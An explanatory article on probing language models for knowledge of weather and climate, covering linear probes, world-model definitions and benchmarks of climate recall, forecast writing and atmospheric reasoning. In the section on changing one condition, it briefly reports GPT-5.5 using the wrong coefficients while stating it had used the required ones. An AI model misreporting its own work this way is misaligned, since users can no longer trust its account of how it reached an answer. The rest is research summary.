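# How language models represent and reason about weather, and what probing studies show about world models

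## What would it mean for a language model to represent the weather?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models readily answer questions about the weather, with statements such as that July is hot in Seville, that snow in Nairobi would be odd, and that a cold front usually brings a drop in temperature. It is less clear how they produce these answers. The network may have stored individual facts, learned which words tend to go together, or formed something closer to an internal model of the atmosphere. Researchers investigate this by asking the models questions and by examining the numbers inside them, which is called probing. Very little probing work deals with weather directly. Most of the relevant work deals with climate, geography or the calendar, and how far its findings apply to weather has to be argued case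 by case.

### Weather and climate

*Weather*, an introductory page by the United Nations' World Meteorological Organization (WMO), defines weather as the state of the atmosphere at a particular time, described by quantities such as temperature, precipitation, pressure, wind and humidity. Climate is the average of those conditions at a place over years or decades. Meteorologists quantify it by computing climate normals, which are averages over a long fixed period. WMO prescribes thirty-year periods for standard normals, such as 1991 to 2020.

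Climate and weather pose different problems for a language model. Cairo's climate normal for July, a long-term average, is the same whenever someone asks for it, and guidebooks and encyclopaedias repeat it in many forms, so a network could store it much as it stores the date of a battle. Tomorrow's weather in Cairo depends on the state of the atmosphere today, which no training text describes. Someone has to supply that state in the question, and the model then has to work out the next state from it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws a similar distinction between a static grasp of the world, made up of fixed facts, and a dynamic one, which the system updates as things change. Knowing climate normals is almost entirely static, but it still helps with predicting weather, since a forecaster who knows nothing about today's conditions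 can do little better than guess the normal.

### Inside the network

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most place names take more than one. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran tens of thousands of names of places and historical figures through Pythia, a family of open research models, and 97% of the names took several tokens, with a median of three. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. For example, if the text is "January in Oslo is usually very cold", the adjustment raises the probability of "cold" after "January in Oslo is usually very".

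The network is a stack of layers. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, which doesn't depend on context, and each layer then adds to those numbers. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "mud" and "fish" than after "loan". Another part works on one token at a time and adds associated facts. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the numbers that stand for the Golden Gate Bridge trigger others that stand for San Francisco. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

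At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of input. In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that many probing studies use, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Many researchers suspect that properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. If so, the activations for the names of warm places might lie further along some direction than those for the names of cold places.

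A sceptic can still hold that the network gets its predictions right only by counting which words follow which on an enormous scale. Beckmann and Queloz reply that researchers can infer little about a network's method from its training task and have to look inside the network to find out.

### Reading a temperature from an activation

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether the activation for a city's name carries the city's July temperature. They run a thousand names through the language model, save the activation at the last token of each, and look up each city's July normal. Then they fit

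predicted temperature = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results. The language model itself stays frozen, and only w and b change.

The usual fitting method is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to look for a map of the world in Llama-2. It chooses the w and b that minimise

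Σ (y − w·x − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the true temperature, the sum runs over the training cities, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Without the λ term, 4,096 weights could match a thousand temperatures perfectly by fitting chance patterns in the data. The term penalises large weights, and researchers choose its strength, λ, by cross-validation among the training cities.

The important measure is the probe's performance on cities that were not in its training data. The table shows an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers, with w = (6, −2) and b = 15.

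| Held-out city | Activation x | Predicted (°C) | True (°C) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| C | (2, 0.5) | 26 | 24 | +2 |
| D | (1.5, −1) | 26 | 28 | −2 |

The squared errors add up to 18, so their average is 4.5. The square root of that average, 2.1 °C, is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical error size that weights large misses heavily. R² compares the probe with a baseline that predicts the average, 20 °C, for every city. The baseline's squared errors add up to 184, so R² = 1 − 18/184, or about 0.90, which means the probe explains 90% of the variance. A perfect probe scores 1, and one no better than the baseline scores 0. R² can also be negative, and a probe that predicted 30 °C for all four cities would score about −2.2.

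Unlike RMSE, R² depends on how much the true temperatures vary. If they had been 18, 20, 20 and 22 °C and the errors the same size, the RMSE would still be 2.1 °C but R² would drop to −1.25, because there was so little variation to explain. Across cities from all over the world, temperatures differ so much that rough knowledge of the region is enough for a high R².

A probe's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In a recorded talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) described a probe that read the contents of beakers from a model's activations after a series of written instructions to pour and mix. The probe was right for about 75% of the beakers, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing ever changed. Another worry is that the probe might learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check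 by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, which a probe can fit only by memorising. Complex probes often did nearly as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, while linear probes mostly did not, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

### Three further tools

Static word embeddings are the natural baseline for a probe on a language model. Each word gets one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, and no network processes the context. As Barenholtz points out, texts about neighbouring places use many of the same words about language, culture and weather, so the vectors for those places are similar. If a probe on these vectors predicts temperature as well as a probe on a language model's activations, the language model's score is not evidence that it represents anything beyond word associations.

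An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see how the output changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) recounts an early example, in which a network trained on Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text.

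Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find candidates for such experiments when they don't know in advance what to look for. These auxiliary networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and people can interpret many of those directions. Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model generated claims that it was the bridge. But Beckmann and Queloz list cases in which the dictionary splits one concept into several, or picks up statistical artefacts instead of anything the network uses.

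### Decodable, used, coherent

"The model represents temperature" can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes them for location: a researcher can recover a place's location from the activations, the system itself can use that information, or the system can use spatial relations to work out routes.

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it on items outside its training set. The evidence is the probe's score on those held-out items, compared with baselines such as static embeddings. The choice of held-out items also matters. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a model might store only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn the right latitude for each country and appear to have found a map in the model. Similarly, a temperature probe could learn to assign a low number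 to "in Norway" and a high one to "in Thailand". Keeping whole countries or continents out of training makes this much harder.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that changing its representation inside the network changes the output accordingly. Even high probe scores cannot establish this because, as Li and colleagues point out, one half of an activation might carry the property while later layers read only the other half. Belinkov reports an experiment in which probes recovered a property that did not help with the task the network had learned. Interventions are the relevant evidence, but their results can be hard to interpret. A failed intervention may only mean that the same information sits in several layers and the researchers changed one of them. If an intervention succeeds at ten times the normal strength, it shows that a direction can steer the output,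 but it says less about what that direction does in ordinary operation.

The strongest claim is that the model has a coherent account of how states relate and change. When a cold front passes a town in northern Europe, the temperature falls, the pressure begins to rise and the wind shifts towards the north-west. If a model has such an account, changing its internal state from "before the front" to "after the front" should change all three together, and its answers about the next few hours should change to match. Tests of this claim therefore check whether an edit spreads to everything it should affect, whether answers to related questions agree, and whether the model can follow a sequence of changes. Andreas describes an edit that made a model treat Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple without changing what it represented about Google. The model used the edited information, but its representation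 of the two companies became inconsistent.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers often ask whether language models have a "world model", but the phrase has no agreed meaning. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) observes that it traditionally meant an explicit model of an environment's dynamics, which an agent can run forward to plan, and that researchers now also use it for any internal representation that captures predictive regularities.

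The older sense comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a large network to form a compressed picture of a game-like environment in space and time, then trained a small controller to act with its help. A recent survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), similarly defines a world model as one that predicts how an environment evolves and how that depends on what the agent does. Since hardly anyone tries to change the weather, this definition reduces to the ability to forecast when applied to the atmosphere.

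Li and colleagues use a much weaker definition. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations, such as a linear probe, gives the same result as a simplified description of the world. For climate, that description could be static, such as the July temperature recorded by a weather station. Because this definition is easy to meet, they add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same thing from the input, "emergent" only if none could read it from the output, and "causal" if it predicts some aspect of what the network produces. They doubt that the map of places in Llama-2 has yet met the "learned" condition, because counts of which words appear near each other (co-occurrence statistics) already contain rough geography. Gurnee and Tegmark call such representations basic ingredients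 of a world model, but not yet a dynamic and causal one.

Andreas treats representation as a matter of degree, using the solar system as an example. A printed map shows sizes and distances. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can also show when the planets will next line up. Only a full simulation can predict what would happen if two planets swapped places. For weather, a chart of July normals is like a map, a device that steps through the usual course of the seasons is like an orrery, and a physics-based forecasting system that can start from any initial state is a simulation. In 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, sets the standard near the top of this scale, requiring compressed models that capture causes and can be simulated. Mitchell saw little evidence at the time that language models had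 them.

In the fullest sense, a language model has a world model of the weather if it internally represents atmospheric states, represents how they relate and change, and uses those representations. Some authors doubt that even this would amount to understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, borrow a thought experiment about a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. A world model could track every domino and still miss the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the states that the model tracks, but they object that a framework that can absorb any concept in this way no longer rules anything out. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and argues that it is a conceptual mistake to hope that richer representations could amount to understanding, because a representation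 always gets its meaning from the people who interpret it.

No probe or intervention could answer that last objection, because it does not depend on what is inside the network. For much the same reason, Li and colleagues would set aside the word "understanding" and ask whether a network builds a world model in a sense that researchers can test by experiment.

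## How much do language models know about the climate of a place?

*Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models know directly, by asking a range of them for the average July temperature at thousands of places and comparing the answers with weather records. The models had no web search or other tools, so any correct answers had to come from training.

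### July temperatures at 15,395 points

The team laid a one-degree grid over the world's land between 60°S and 85°N, which gave 15,395 points. The prompt for each point contained its coordinates and, where a geocoding service could supply them, the names of the country, the state or region, and the nearest city. The team asked each model for the point's mean July air temperature two metres above the ground for 1991 to 2020, a climate normal, and told it to return only a number. They repeated this ten times per point for each model and averaged the answers. They took the true values from ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a gridded record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

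The table shows the RMSE, in °C, of twelve of the models. A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of weights. The team also ran most models without the place names, and the last two columns show the results.

| Model | With place names | Coordinates only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.49 | not tested | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.67 | 5.29 | +44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.68 | 5.57 | +51% |
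| Gemma 27B | 4.49 | 7.05 | +57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.10 | 6.48 | +27% |
| Gemma 12B | 5.18 | 6.31 | +22% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.24 | 6.92 | +32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.51 | 5.57 | +1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.91 | 5.92 | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.99 | 7.94 | −1% |
| ClimateGPT 70B | 10.20 | not tested | – |

GPT-5 did best, and most models had errors between 3 and 6 °C. Their July temperature maps looked broadly right, with hot subtropical deserts, warm tropics, and cooler mountains and high latitudes. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but age mattered too. Llama 2, from 2023, did worse with 70 billion weights than Gemma did with 12 billion.

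The worst result came from ClimateGPT, a version of Llama 2 trained further on texts about climate. Both models were too warm on average, with almost the same bias (3.9 °C for ClimateGPT and 3.8 °C for Llama 2), but ClimateGPT's errors varied more. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so the reported figures imply that the errors had a standard deviation of about 7.1 °C for Llama 2 and 9.4 °C for ClimateGPT. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that further training on climate texts does not necessarily improve a model's recall of numbers. That seems fair, although it rests on one pair of models. Climate reports also contain much more about emissions and policy than about July temperatures in particular towns.

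An error of 3.49 °C is hard to judge without a much simpler method to compare it with. The paper does not report the RMSE of guessing the global average everywhere, and a short formula would be a better baseline. National Geographic's teaching page *mapmaker surface air temperature* lists latitude, elevation and nearness to water as the main influences on temperature. A formula with those three inputs could reproduce much of the map without any information about individual places. Until someone runs that comparison, the scores show that the better models capture the broad pattern of the world's climate, but not how much local detail they capture. The models at the bottom of the table may not capture even the broad pattern.

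### What the place names add

Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the RMSE rose by 27% on average when they withheld the place names, but the average rise across the thirteen pairs of runs in their table is about 18%. Hardly any of the models were close to that average. The error rose by between 22% and 57% in six pairs and barely changed in the other seven. For Mistral Nemo, one of those seven, RMSE and bias were identical to two decimal places with and without names. Perhaps the models in these seven pairs made no use of the names, or perhaps their two prompts differed less than the team intended.

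Coordinates alone identify a place exactly and give its latitude, the most useful single fact about its temperature. If a model had something like a temperature map that it could look up by coordinates, "Norway" and "Tromsø" would add little, yet some models did respond to the names. The study suggests that training texts link climate to place names much more often than to pairs of numbers, and a later study of a different task supports this explanation. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested six "decision models", which are language models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Given only coordinates, the models were poor at predicting what a photograph or satellite image of the spot would show. The paper concludes that such models know a great deal about named places but struggle to use coordinates written as text.

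Even so, a model could have a good internal map and be bad at finding a point on it from a latitude and longitude, much as a person who knows a city well can be lost when given a grid reference. Probing studies avoid this problem by giving the model place names instead of coordinates.

### Mountains and ice

The errors depended heavily on altitude. The next table gives GPT-5's results by altitude band. A positive bias means the answers were too warm. The last column shows how much colder than at sea level the air should be in the middle of each band, given that air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude.

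| Altitude (m) | Share of points | RMSE (°C) | Bias (°C) | Expected cooling (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | 60.5% | 1.93 | −0.14 | 1.6 |
| 500–1,000 | 19.2% | 2.30 | +0.61 | 4.9 |
| 1,000–1,500 | 10.3% | 3.11 | +1.50 | 8.1 |
| 1,500–2,000 | 3.9% | 5.23 | +3.76 | 11.4 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 2.3% | 8.49 | +7.27 | 14.6 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 1.4% | 11.66 | +10.64 | 17.9 |
| 3,000–3,500 | 0.6% | 12.44 | +10.92 | 21.1 |
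| 3,500–4,000 | 0.5% | 11.24 | +8.58 | 24.4 |
| above 4,000 | 1.5% | 11.29 | +9.47 | over 26 |

About two-thirds of GPT-5's total squared error comes from the tenth of the points that lie above 1,500 m. Its RMSE over the other points is only about 2.2 °C.

At 2.75 km, the middle of the band from 2,500 to 3,000 m, the air should be about 2.75 × 6.5 = 17.9 °C colder than at sea level. GPT-5's answers for this band were 10.6 °C too warm on average, so they included only about 7 °C of cooling. That is about 40% of the expected amount and would suit places at about 1,100 m. Kuznetsov and colleagues take such errors as a sign that models have difficulty encoding how temperature depends on elevation.

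The calculation is rough because the 6.5 °C figure is an average, and the actual rate varies with region and season. The method also assumes that GPT-5 would have been right about the same spots at sea level. The missing share of the cooling is about an eighth in the band around 750 m, 60% around 2,750 m, and a little over a third around 3,750 m. If GPT-5 simply applied too little cooling per kilometre, that share would be about the same at every height, so the result is hard to read as a weak grasp of the rule.

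More likely, GPT-5 answered for the nearest town it knew. Mountain towns mostly lie in valleys, which are lower and warmer than the land around them, while ERA5 gives an average for the whole grid cell, so a correct answer for the town would count as an error. Greenland would make this much worse, because its towns are all on the coast while much of its ice sheet lies between 2,000 and 3,200 m. The ice sheet also probably supplies a large part of the points in the worst elevation bands, since lines of longitude converge towards the poles and grid points at 72°N are less than a third as far apart from east to west as at the equator. Most points above 3,500 m are in Tibet and the Andes, where some towns are also very high (Lhasa is at about 3,650 m), which would explain why the bias stops growing near the top of the table. However, the team tested GPT-5 only with place names, so its results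 cannot show whether the names caused the problem.

The models may also not know how high a place is. Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), in *The World As Large Language Models See It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the elevation of 840 points spread evenly across Austria. GPT-4o's answers were too low by 114 m on average and Gemini's by 44 m. If temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of elevation, those errors would make temperature estimates only 0.7 and 0.3 °C too warm, whereas a warm bias of 10.6 °C would require an underestimate of about 1,600 m. Still, some individual answers were more than 1,000 m too low, and models may well do worse in the middle of an ice sheet, which is less thoroughly documented than Austria.

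An easy way to separate these explanations would be to state the altitude of each point in the prompt. If the warm bias disappeared, that would mean the models had the rule but lacked the altitudes. If the bias remained, the paper's explanation would look much stronger.

### How the climate has changed

The team also asked the models how much July had warmed at each point between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but the correlation between its pattern of warming across the points and ERA5's was close to zero. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, gave roughly 0.8 °C almost everywhere.

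A model needs very little knowledge to get the average warming right. News stories and encyclopaedias often report that the world has warmed by about a degree, and a model that gave that figure for every location would match the average but miss all the variation between places. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that warming at a single location is rarely mentioned outside scientific publications. They infer that models do not build a history for each place from scattered mentions of its weather in different decades.

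Using July may have made the test harder than it looks. The best-known regional fact about warming is that the Arctic warms fastest, but most of that extra warming comes in autumn and winter, and very little in July. A model that applied the annual pattern to July would overestimate Arctic warming. ERA5's regional trends are also less certain for the 1950s, when there were fewer observations. Neither point is likely to explain a correlation near zero on its own, but a test with annual averages would be fairer.

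In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked six models to rate how warm or cold a month had been, from −3 to +3, based on German weather reports written between 1500 and 2000. As the reports became more recent, the models' ratings grew warmer relative to those derived by climate historians, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. This drift stayed about the same when they removed explicit dates and retested four of the models, though old spellings could still have revealed a report's age. Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models assume present-day warmth whatever the text describes. But that assumption should shift the ratings in the same direction in every century, whereas the ratings were too cold before 1800 and too warm afterwards. The drift is also small, since the year explains only 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors.

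Of the language models in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ratings that followed the historians' most closely, with a correlation of 0.32. A simple regression on the words and word pairs in each report, without a language model, reached the same correlation with about half the error.

### Rainfall, other months and newer models

The main evidence on rainfall is older than the evidence on July temperature. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had models rate 2,000 populated places from 0.0 to 9.9 on several topics, including average temperature and annual precipitation. They scored the ratings by rank correlation, which compares the order of the places and ignores the size of the differences. A perfect ordering would score 1, and the highest scores were 0.89 for temperature and 0.84 for precipitation.

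So the best models of early 2024 could already sort the world's inhabited places from dry to wet quite well. But rank correlation is a lenient measure because it only checks order. A model that rated Khartoum 5.2 and Oslo 4.8 for temperature would get full credit, even though the ratings are close and the cities are more than 20 °C apart. A sample of populated places also leaves out most of the ice and high mountains where the July answers were wrong.

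Results for December are much weaker. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked models for the typical daily temperature and precipitation in December in 25 cities, as a probability distribution with a centre and a spread. They counted how many days of real observations a basic statistical model would need to predict other December days better than the language model did. Often two days were enough, the minimum needed to calculate a spread. The language models did slightly better on large cities, which texts mention more often, but not clearly better on cities in English-speaking countries.

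These figures all predate current models. Wongso and colleagues repeated the temperature and precipitation ratings in November 2026 on newer systems, including a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but they too used rank correlation, which cannot show errors in degrees or millimetres. Climate Dynamics, the group that wrote the software for the July test, says on its code page that the software can also be used to test models on precipitation, but the group's published results cover only July temperature. Its more recent work describes systems in which language models fetch climate data from databases and analyse them, which makes recall much less important (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Large Language Models into Climate and Geoscientific Data Workflows*). Nobody appears to have repeated the July test on the models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

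### Pattern matching or physics?

Kuznetsov and colleagues describe language models as "statistical pattern matchers" with no causal model of the atmosphere, and say that recalling numbers accurately would not amount to physical understanding. They are right about recall, since a printed almanac would score perfectly on their test. Their description of the models may also be right, but their data cannot establish it.

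A model that had memorised July temperatures for fifty thousand towns, and always gave the figure for the nearest one, would do well in the lowlands but give temperatures that were too high in the mountains. So would a model that could correctly apply the rule that air cools as it rises but had only rough information about the elevation of most places. Both could also miss the regional pattern of warming, because it depends on winds, soils, ocean currents and air pollution, and knowing the physics is not enough to work out how these changed in a given region after 1950.

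The results count against the simplest form of memorisation, in which a model repeats a published figure for each point. Many of the grid points are in uninhabited areas that no guidebook describes, so the models must have extrapolated from what they had learned about other places. They could have roughly averaged the values for nearby places, which is pattern matching, or adjusted for height and distance from the sea, which is closer to physics. It is harder to tell which they did because they were told to return only a number. Some of the models, such as GPT-5, can reason before they answer, but others had to answer immediately, and a meteorologist who had to do the same would also make mistakes about unfamiliar mountains.

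A better test of physical knowledge would change one condition and keep the rest fixed. For instance, a researcher could describe two invented villages in the same valley system, at 500 m and 2,500 m, and ask for the July temperature of each. No text contains the answer, but a model that can apply the rule that temperature falls with altitude should make the upper village about 13 °C colder. Such questions test whether a model can reason from given conditions, as it must to forecast the weather.

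## Can language models reason about weather and forecast it?

Researchers have tested language models on many weather tasks and often call all of them forecasting, but the tasks require different abilities. Explaining a forecast only requires putting a given description of the future atmosphere into words. Reasoning from given conditions requires inferring what follows from observations or from a problem's stated assumptions. Forecasting requires producing the future weather itself, which depends most on knowing how the atmosphere changes.

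### Explaining a forecast

Several times a day, each office of the US National Weather Service publishes an Area Forecast Discussion, a technical summary of the coming weather and the reasons for it. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) pairs 1,367,041 of these discussions from 117 offices with charts from the Global Forecast System, the US government's physics-based weather model. Each chart shows the average forecast for the next two days, including how far temperatures depart from normal, the winds about 1.5 km up, and the pattern of high and low pressure about 5.5 km up. A yellow box marks one office's area, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, has to write the discussion for that area. The chart already contains the forecast, so the model's task is to translate it into words.

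In *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (UVA Research News, 2026), Higgins says that a model has to name the right features and put them in the right place, as well as produce plausible language. The usual automatic measures of text quality can miss errors in these details. In one case, a model described a trough of low pressure over the south-eastern United States where the forecaster had described a ridge of high pressure. The measures did not clearly distinguish the model's text from a correct description.

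The team therefore devised a score based only on pressure systems and their locations. The score is the product of two numbers, coverage and match. Coverage is the share of all systems mentioned in the two texts that have a counterpart at a related location in the other text. Match compares the proportion of lows among those systems in the model's text and the forecaster's. It is 1 if the proportions are the same and falls as they diverge. If half of the systems have a counterpart and all of those are highs, coverage is 0.5, match is 1 and the score is 0.5.

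The table gives the scores for single areas and for all areas of the country combined. In weather forecasting, climatology means always predicting what is usual for the place and season. Here it means reusing a randomly chosen discussion that the same office wrote in the same month of an earlier year.

| System | Single area | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned on the discussions | 0.26 | 0.63 |
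| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned on the discussions | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Climatology | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, without the chart | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, not fine-tuned | 0.12 | 0.65 |

No model beat climatology on the whole-country score, which Higgins and colleagues regard as a key limitation. But across its 117 discussions, each system they tested mentioned pressure systems almost everywhere, with coverage of at least 0.93. The whole-country score therefore depends mainly on the overall balance of highs and lows, which an old discussion from the same month will often get about right. The single-area scores are a better test of whether a model can read the chart. On those, the fine-tuned models clearly beat climatology, while Gemini only equalled it.

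Gemini may also have had misleading instructions. The prompt printed in the paper's appendix describes the coloured shading as rainfall, but the paper's description of the charts says it shows temperature. Unlike the fine-tuned models, Gemini could not learn the real meaning of the colours from examples. This might help explain why it scored only 0.04 for single areas on a version of the test about warm and cold fronts, against 0.09 for climatology and 0.19 for the best fine-tuned model. Gemini's discussions scored highest for meteorological accuracy, with 0.42 against 0.28 for the next best, but the grader was another Gemini model, and no forecasters graded the texts.

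*AFDBench* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) gave a model with 7 billion weights the forecast as numbers, so it did not have to read a chart. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with the supplied data and for writing in the Weather Service's format and vocabulary. The model mostly learned to sound like a forecaster. Its score for using the same technical terms as the forecaster nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62, while the share of the forecaster's numbers that also appeared in its text stayed at about 14%. That share could not have risen very far, because the model received the forecast for a single moment and forecasters write about the whole week. Agreement with the supplied data rose from 0.88 to 0.94, but the check was lenient. For temperature, a text got full marks if it contained any number within 3 °F of the supplied value.

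### Inferring what follows from given conditions

Forecasters anticipate severe storms by looking for a combination of conditions, such as moisture, unstable air and winds that change with height. *WeatherQA* (Ma, Hua et al., 2024) gave vision-language models maps of these conditions and asked which of four areas was most likely to have severe weather in the next few hours. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That margin is hard to interpret because the wrong options were areas that had severe weather on other, randomly chosen dates. A model that knew where storms usually occur in a given month could have beaten 25% without the maps.

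In a second task, the models had to choose how serious the threat was. Always choosing the category "watch unlikely" would have scored 50%, while the best model, which was fine-tuned on earlier cases, scored 45%. Four forecasters from the US Storm Prediction Center gave short discussions written by GPT-4o an average score of 2.3 out of 9. They noted that the models often focused on one or two ingredients and missed the wider situation. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do much better.

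Multiple-choice tests remain common. *Weather-R1* (2026) introduced a set of 15,400 multiple-choice questions about weather maps, also named WeatherQA. One weakness of the format is that models may have memorised the answers. To test for this on written problems, *AtmosSci-Bench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) turned 67 graduate-level problems into templates whose numbers could be changed, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Models trained to reason step by step did best but still had some trouble when the numbers changed.

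Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave the same problems to newer models, with and without the four options. GPT-5.5 chose the right option 80% of the time, but without the options it came within 5% of the official value on only half of the problems. Some of this gap came from mistakes in the official answers, which affected 19 of the 67 templates. After the team removed those templates and corrected for lucky guesses, the options still raised accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. One reason, the responses show, is that models often calculated a wrong value and then picked the option closest to it.

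The same team built a new test, AtmosCoder-Bench, from 436 textbook problems on subjects such as winds, clouds and radiation. Models had to write a program that calculated each answer. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 97.6% right, and the weakest of the general-purpose models, Qwen 2.5 72B from 2024, got 41.1%. Current models can therefore do the standard calculations of atmospheric science. Changing the numbers or the wording made no significant difference to any model's score, so the models are not simply repeating published answers.

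### Changing one condition

A model could still pass such a test by recognising the type of problem and applying the usual formula. A one-change test, like the one suggested earlier with two invented villages, can detect this. If the only relevant fact changes and the answer stays the same, the model did not use that fact. *VisualFLIP* (2026) gives this reasoning for its own test, which uses pairs of images unrelated to weather.

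Ran and colleagues changed one condition of a textbook problem in atmospheric science so that the standard method no longer worked. For instance, a common formula for wind speed assumes that the force from the Earth's rotation balances the force from pressure differences. The formula fails at the equator because the force from rotation vanishes there. The team worked out in advance what answer a model would get if it used the standard method anyway, so they could tell this error from an arithmetic mistake.

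When a model had solved the original version of a problem, its failure rate on the altered version ranged from 36% for the weakest model setting to 3% for the strongest. The paper concludes that even frontier models are still weak when conditions rule out a familiar method, but a 3% failure rate hardly supports that as a general conclusion. Almost all of the models did fail certain problems, however. In the clearest case, seven of the nine settings gave exactly the wrong value that the team had predicted. Independent mistakes would be very unlikely to produce the same number, so these models almost certainly used the standard method and ignored the change.

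Another problem in the study concerned how pollution spreads on a "totally overcast night". On a clear night the ground loses heat to space and cools the air just above it. This cold air stays near the ground, so pollution mixes upwards only slowly, and meteorologists call the air stable. Clouds prevent much of the heat loss, so on an overcast night the air is neutral and pollution mixes more easily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro classed the air as stable because it was night. GPT-5.5 got this step right but used the wrong set of coefficients, while stating that it had used the one the problem required. Across all the models, only 2 of 48 attempts succeeded.

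### Forecasting and its two baselines

Climatology and persistence are the two standard baselines for a forecast. Persistence predicts no change, so tomorrow's forecast is today's weather. It is hard to beat over a few hours or during a settled spell. Climatology is hard to beat more than about ten days ahead, when even the best physical models have little skill at predicting the weather on a particular day.

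A forecaster can score well by predicting close to the average, without knowing how weather develops. Suppose a town normally gets 2 mm of rain a day at this time of year. Over ten days, its only rain is a 20 mm storm on day 6. The table compares climatology and persistence with a forecaster who correctly predicted a 20 mm storm but expected it on day 5.

| Forecast | Prediction | Sum of squared errors | RMSE (mm) | R² |
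|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 2 mm every day | 9 × 2² + 18² = 360 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Persistence | the previous day's rain | 20² + 20² = 800 | 8.9 | −1.2 |
| Storm a day early | 20 mm on day 5, otherwise dry | 20² + 20² = 800 | 8.9 | −1.2 |

A forecaster who predicts a storm but gets its timing wrong can have a larger squared error than someone who predicts only the long-term average, known as climatology. The mistimed storm counts as two errors, once for the predicted rain that did not fall and once for the rain that fell at another time. Correlation can also make climatology look more skillful than it is. In a city with wet winters and dry summers, the monthly averages will closely track the actual monthly totals in almost any year. Meteorologists therefore often subtract the average first and score only the departures from it.

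GPT-4o behaved much like climatology in an early test of rainfall forecasting for 15 US cities. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Climate Forecasting*, Wang and Karimi (2024) told the model that the date was 30 September 2023 and asked for daily rainfall over the next 15 days and monthly rainfall over the next 12 months. In one version it received no weather data, and in another it received a forecast from an "expert model", a small neural network trained on past temperatures and rainfall. The RMSE of GPT-4o's daily forecasts was 0.23 without the expert model's forecast and 0.20 with it, apparently in inches. The expert model's own RMSE was 0.06.

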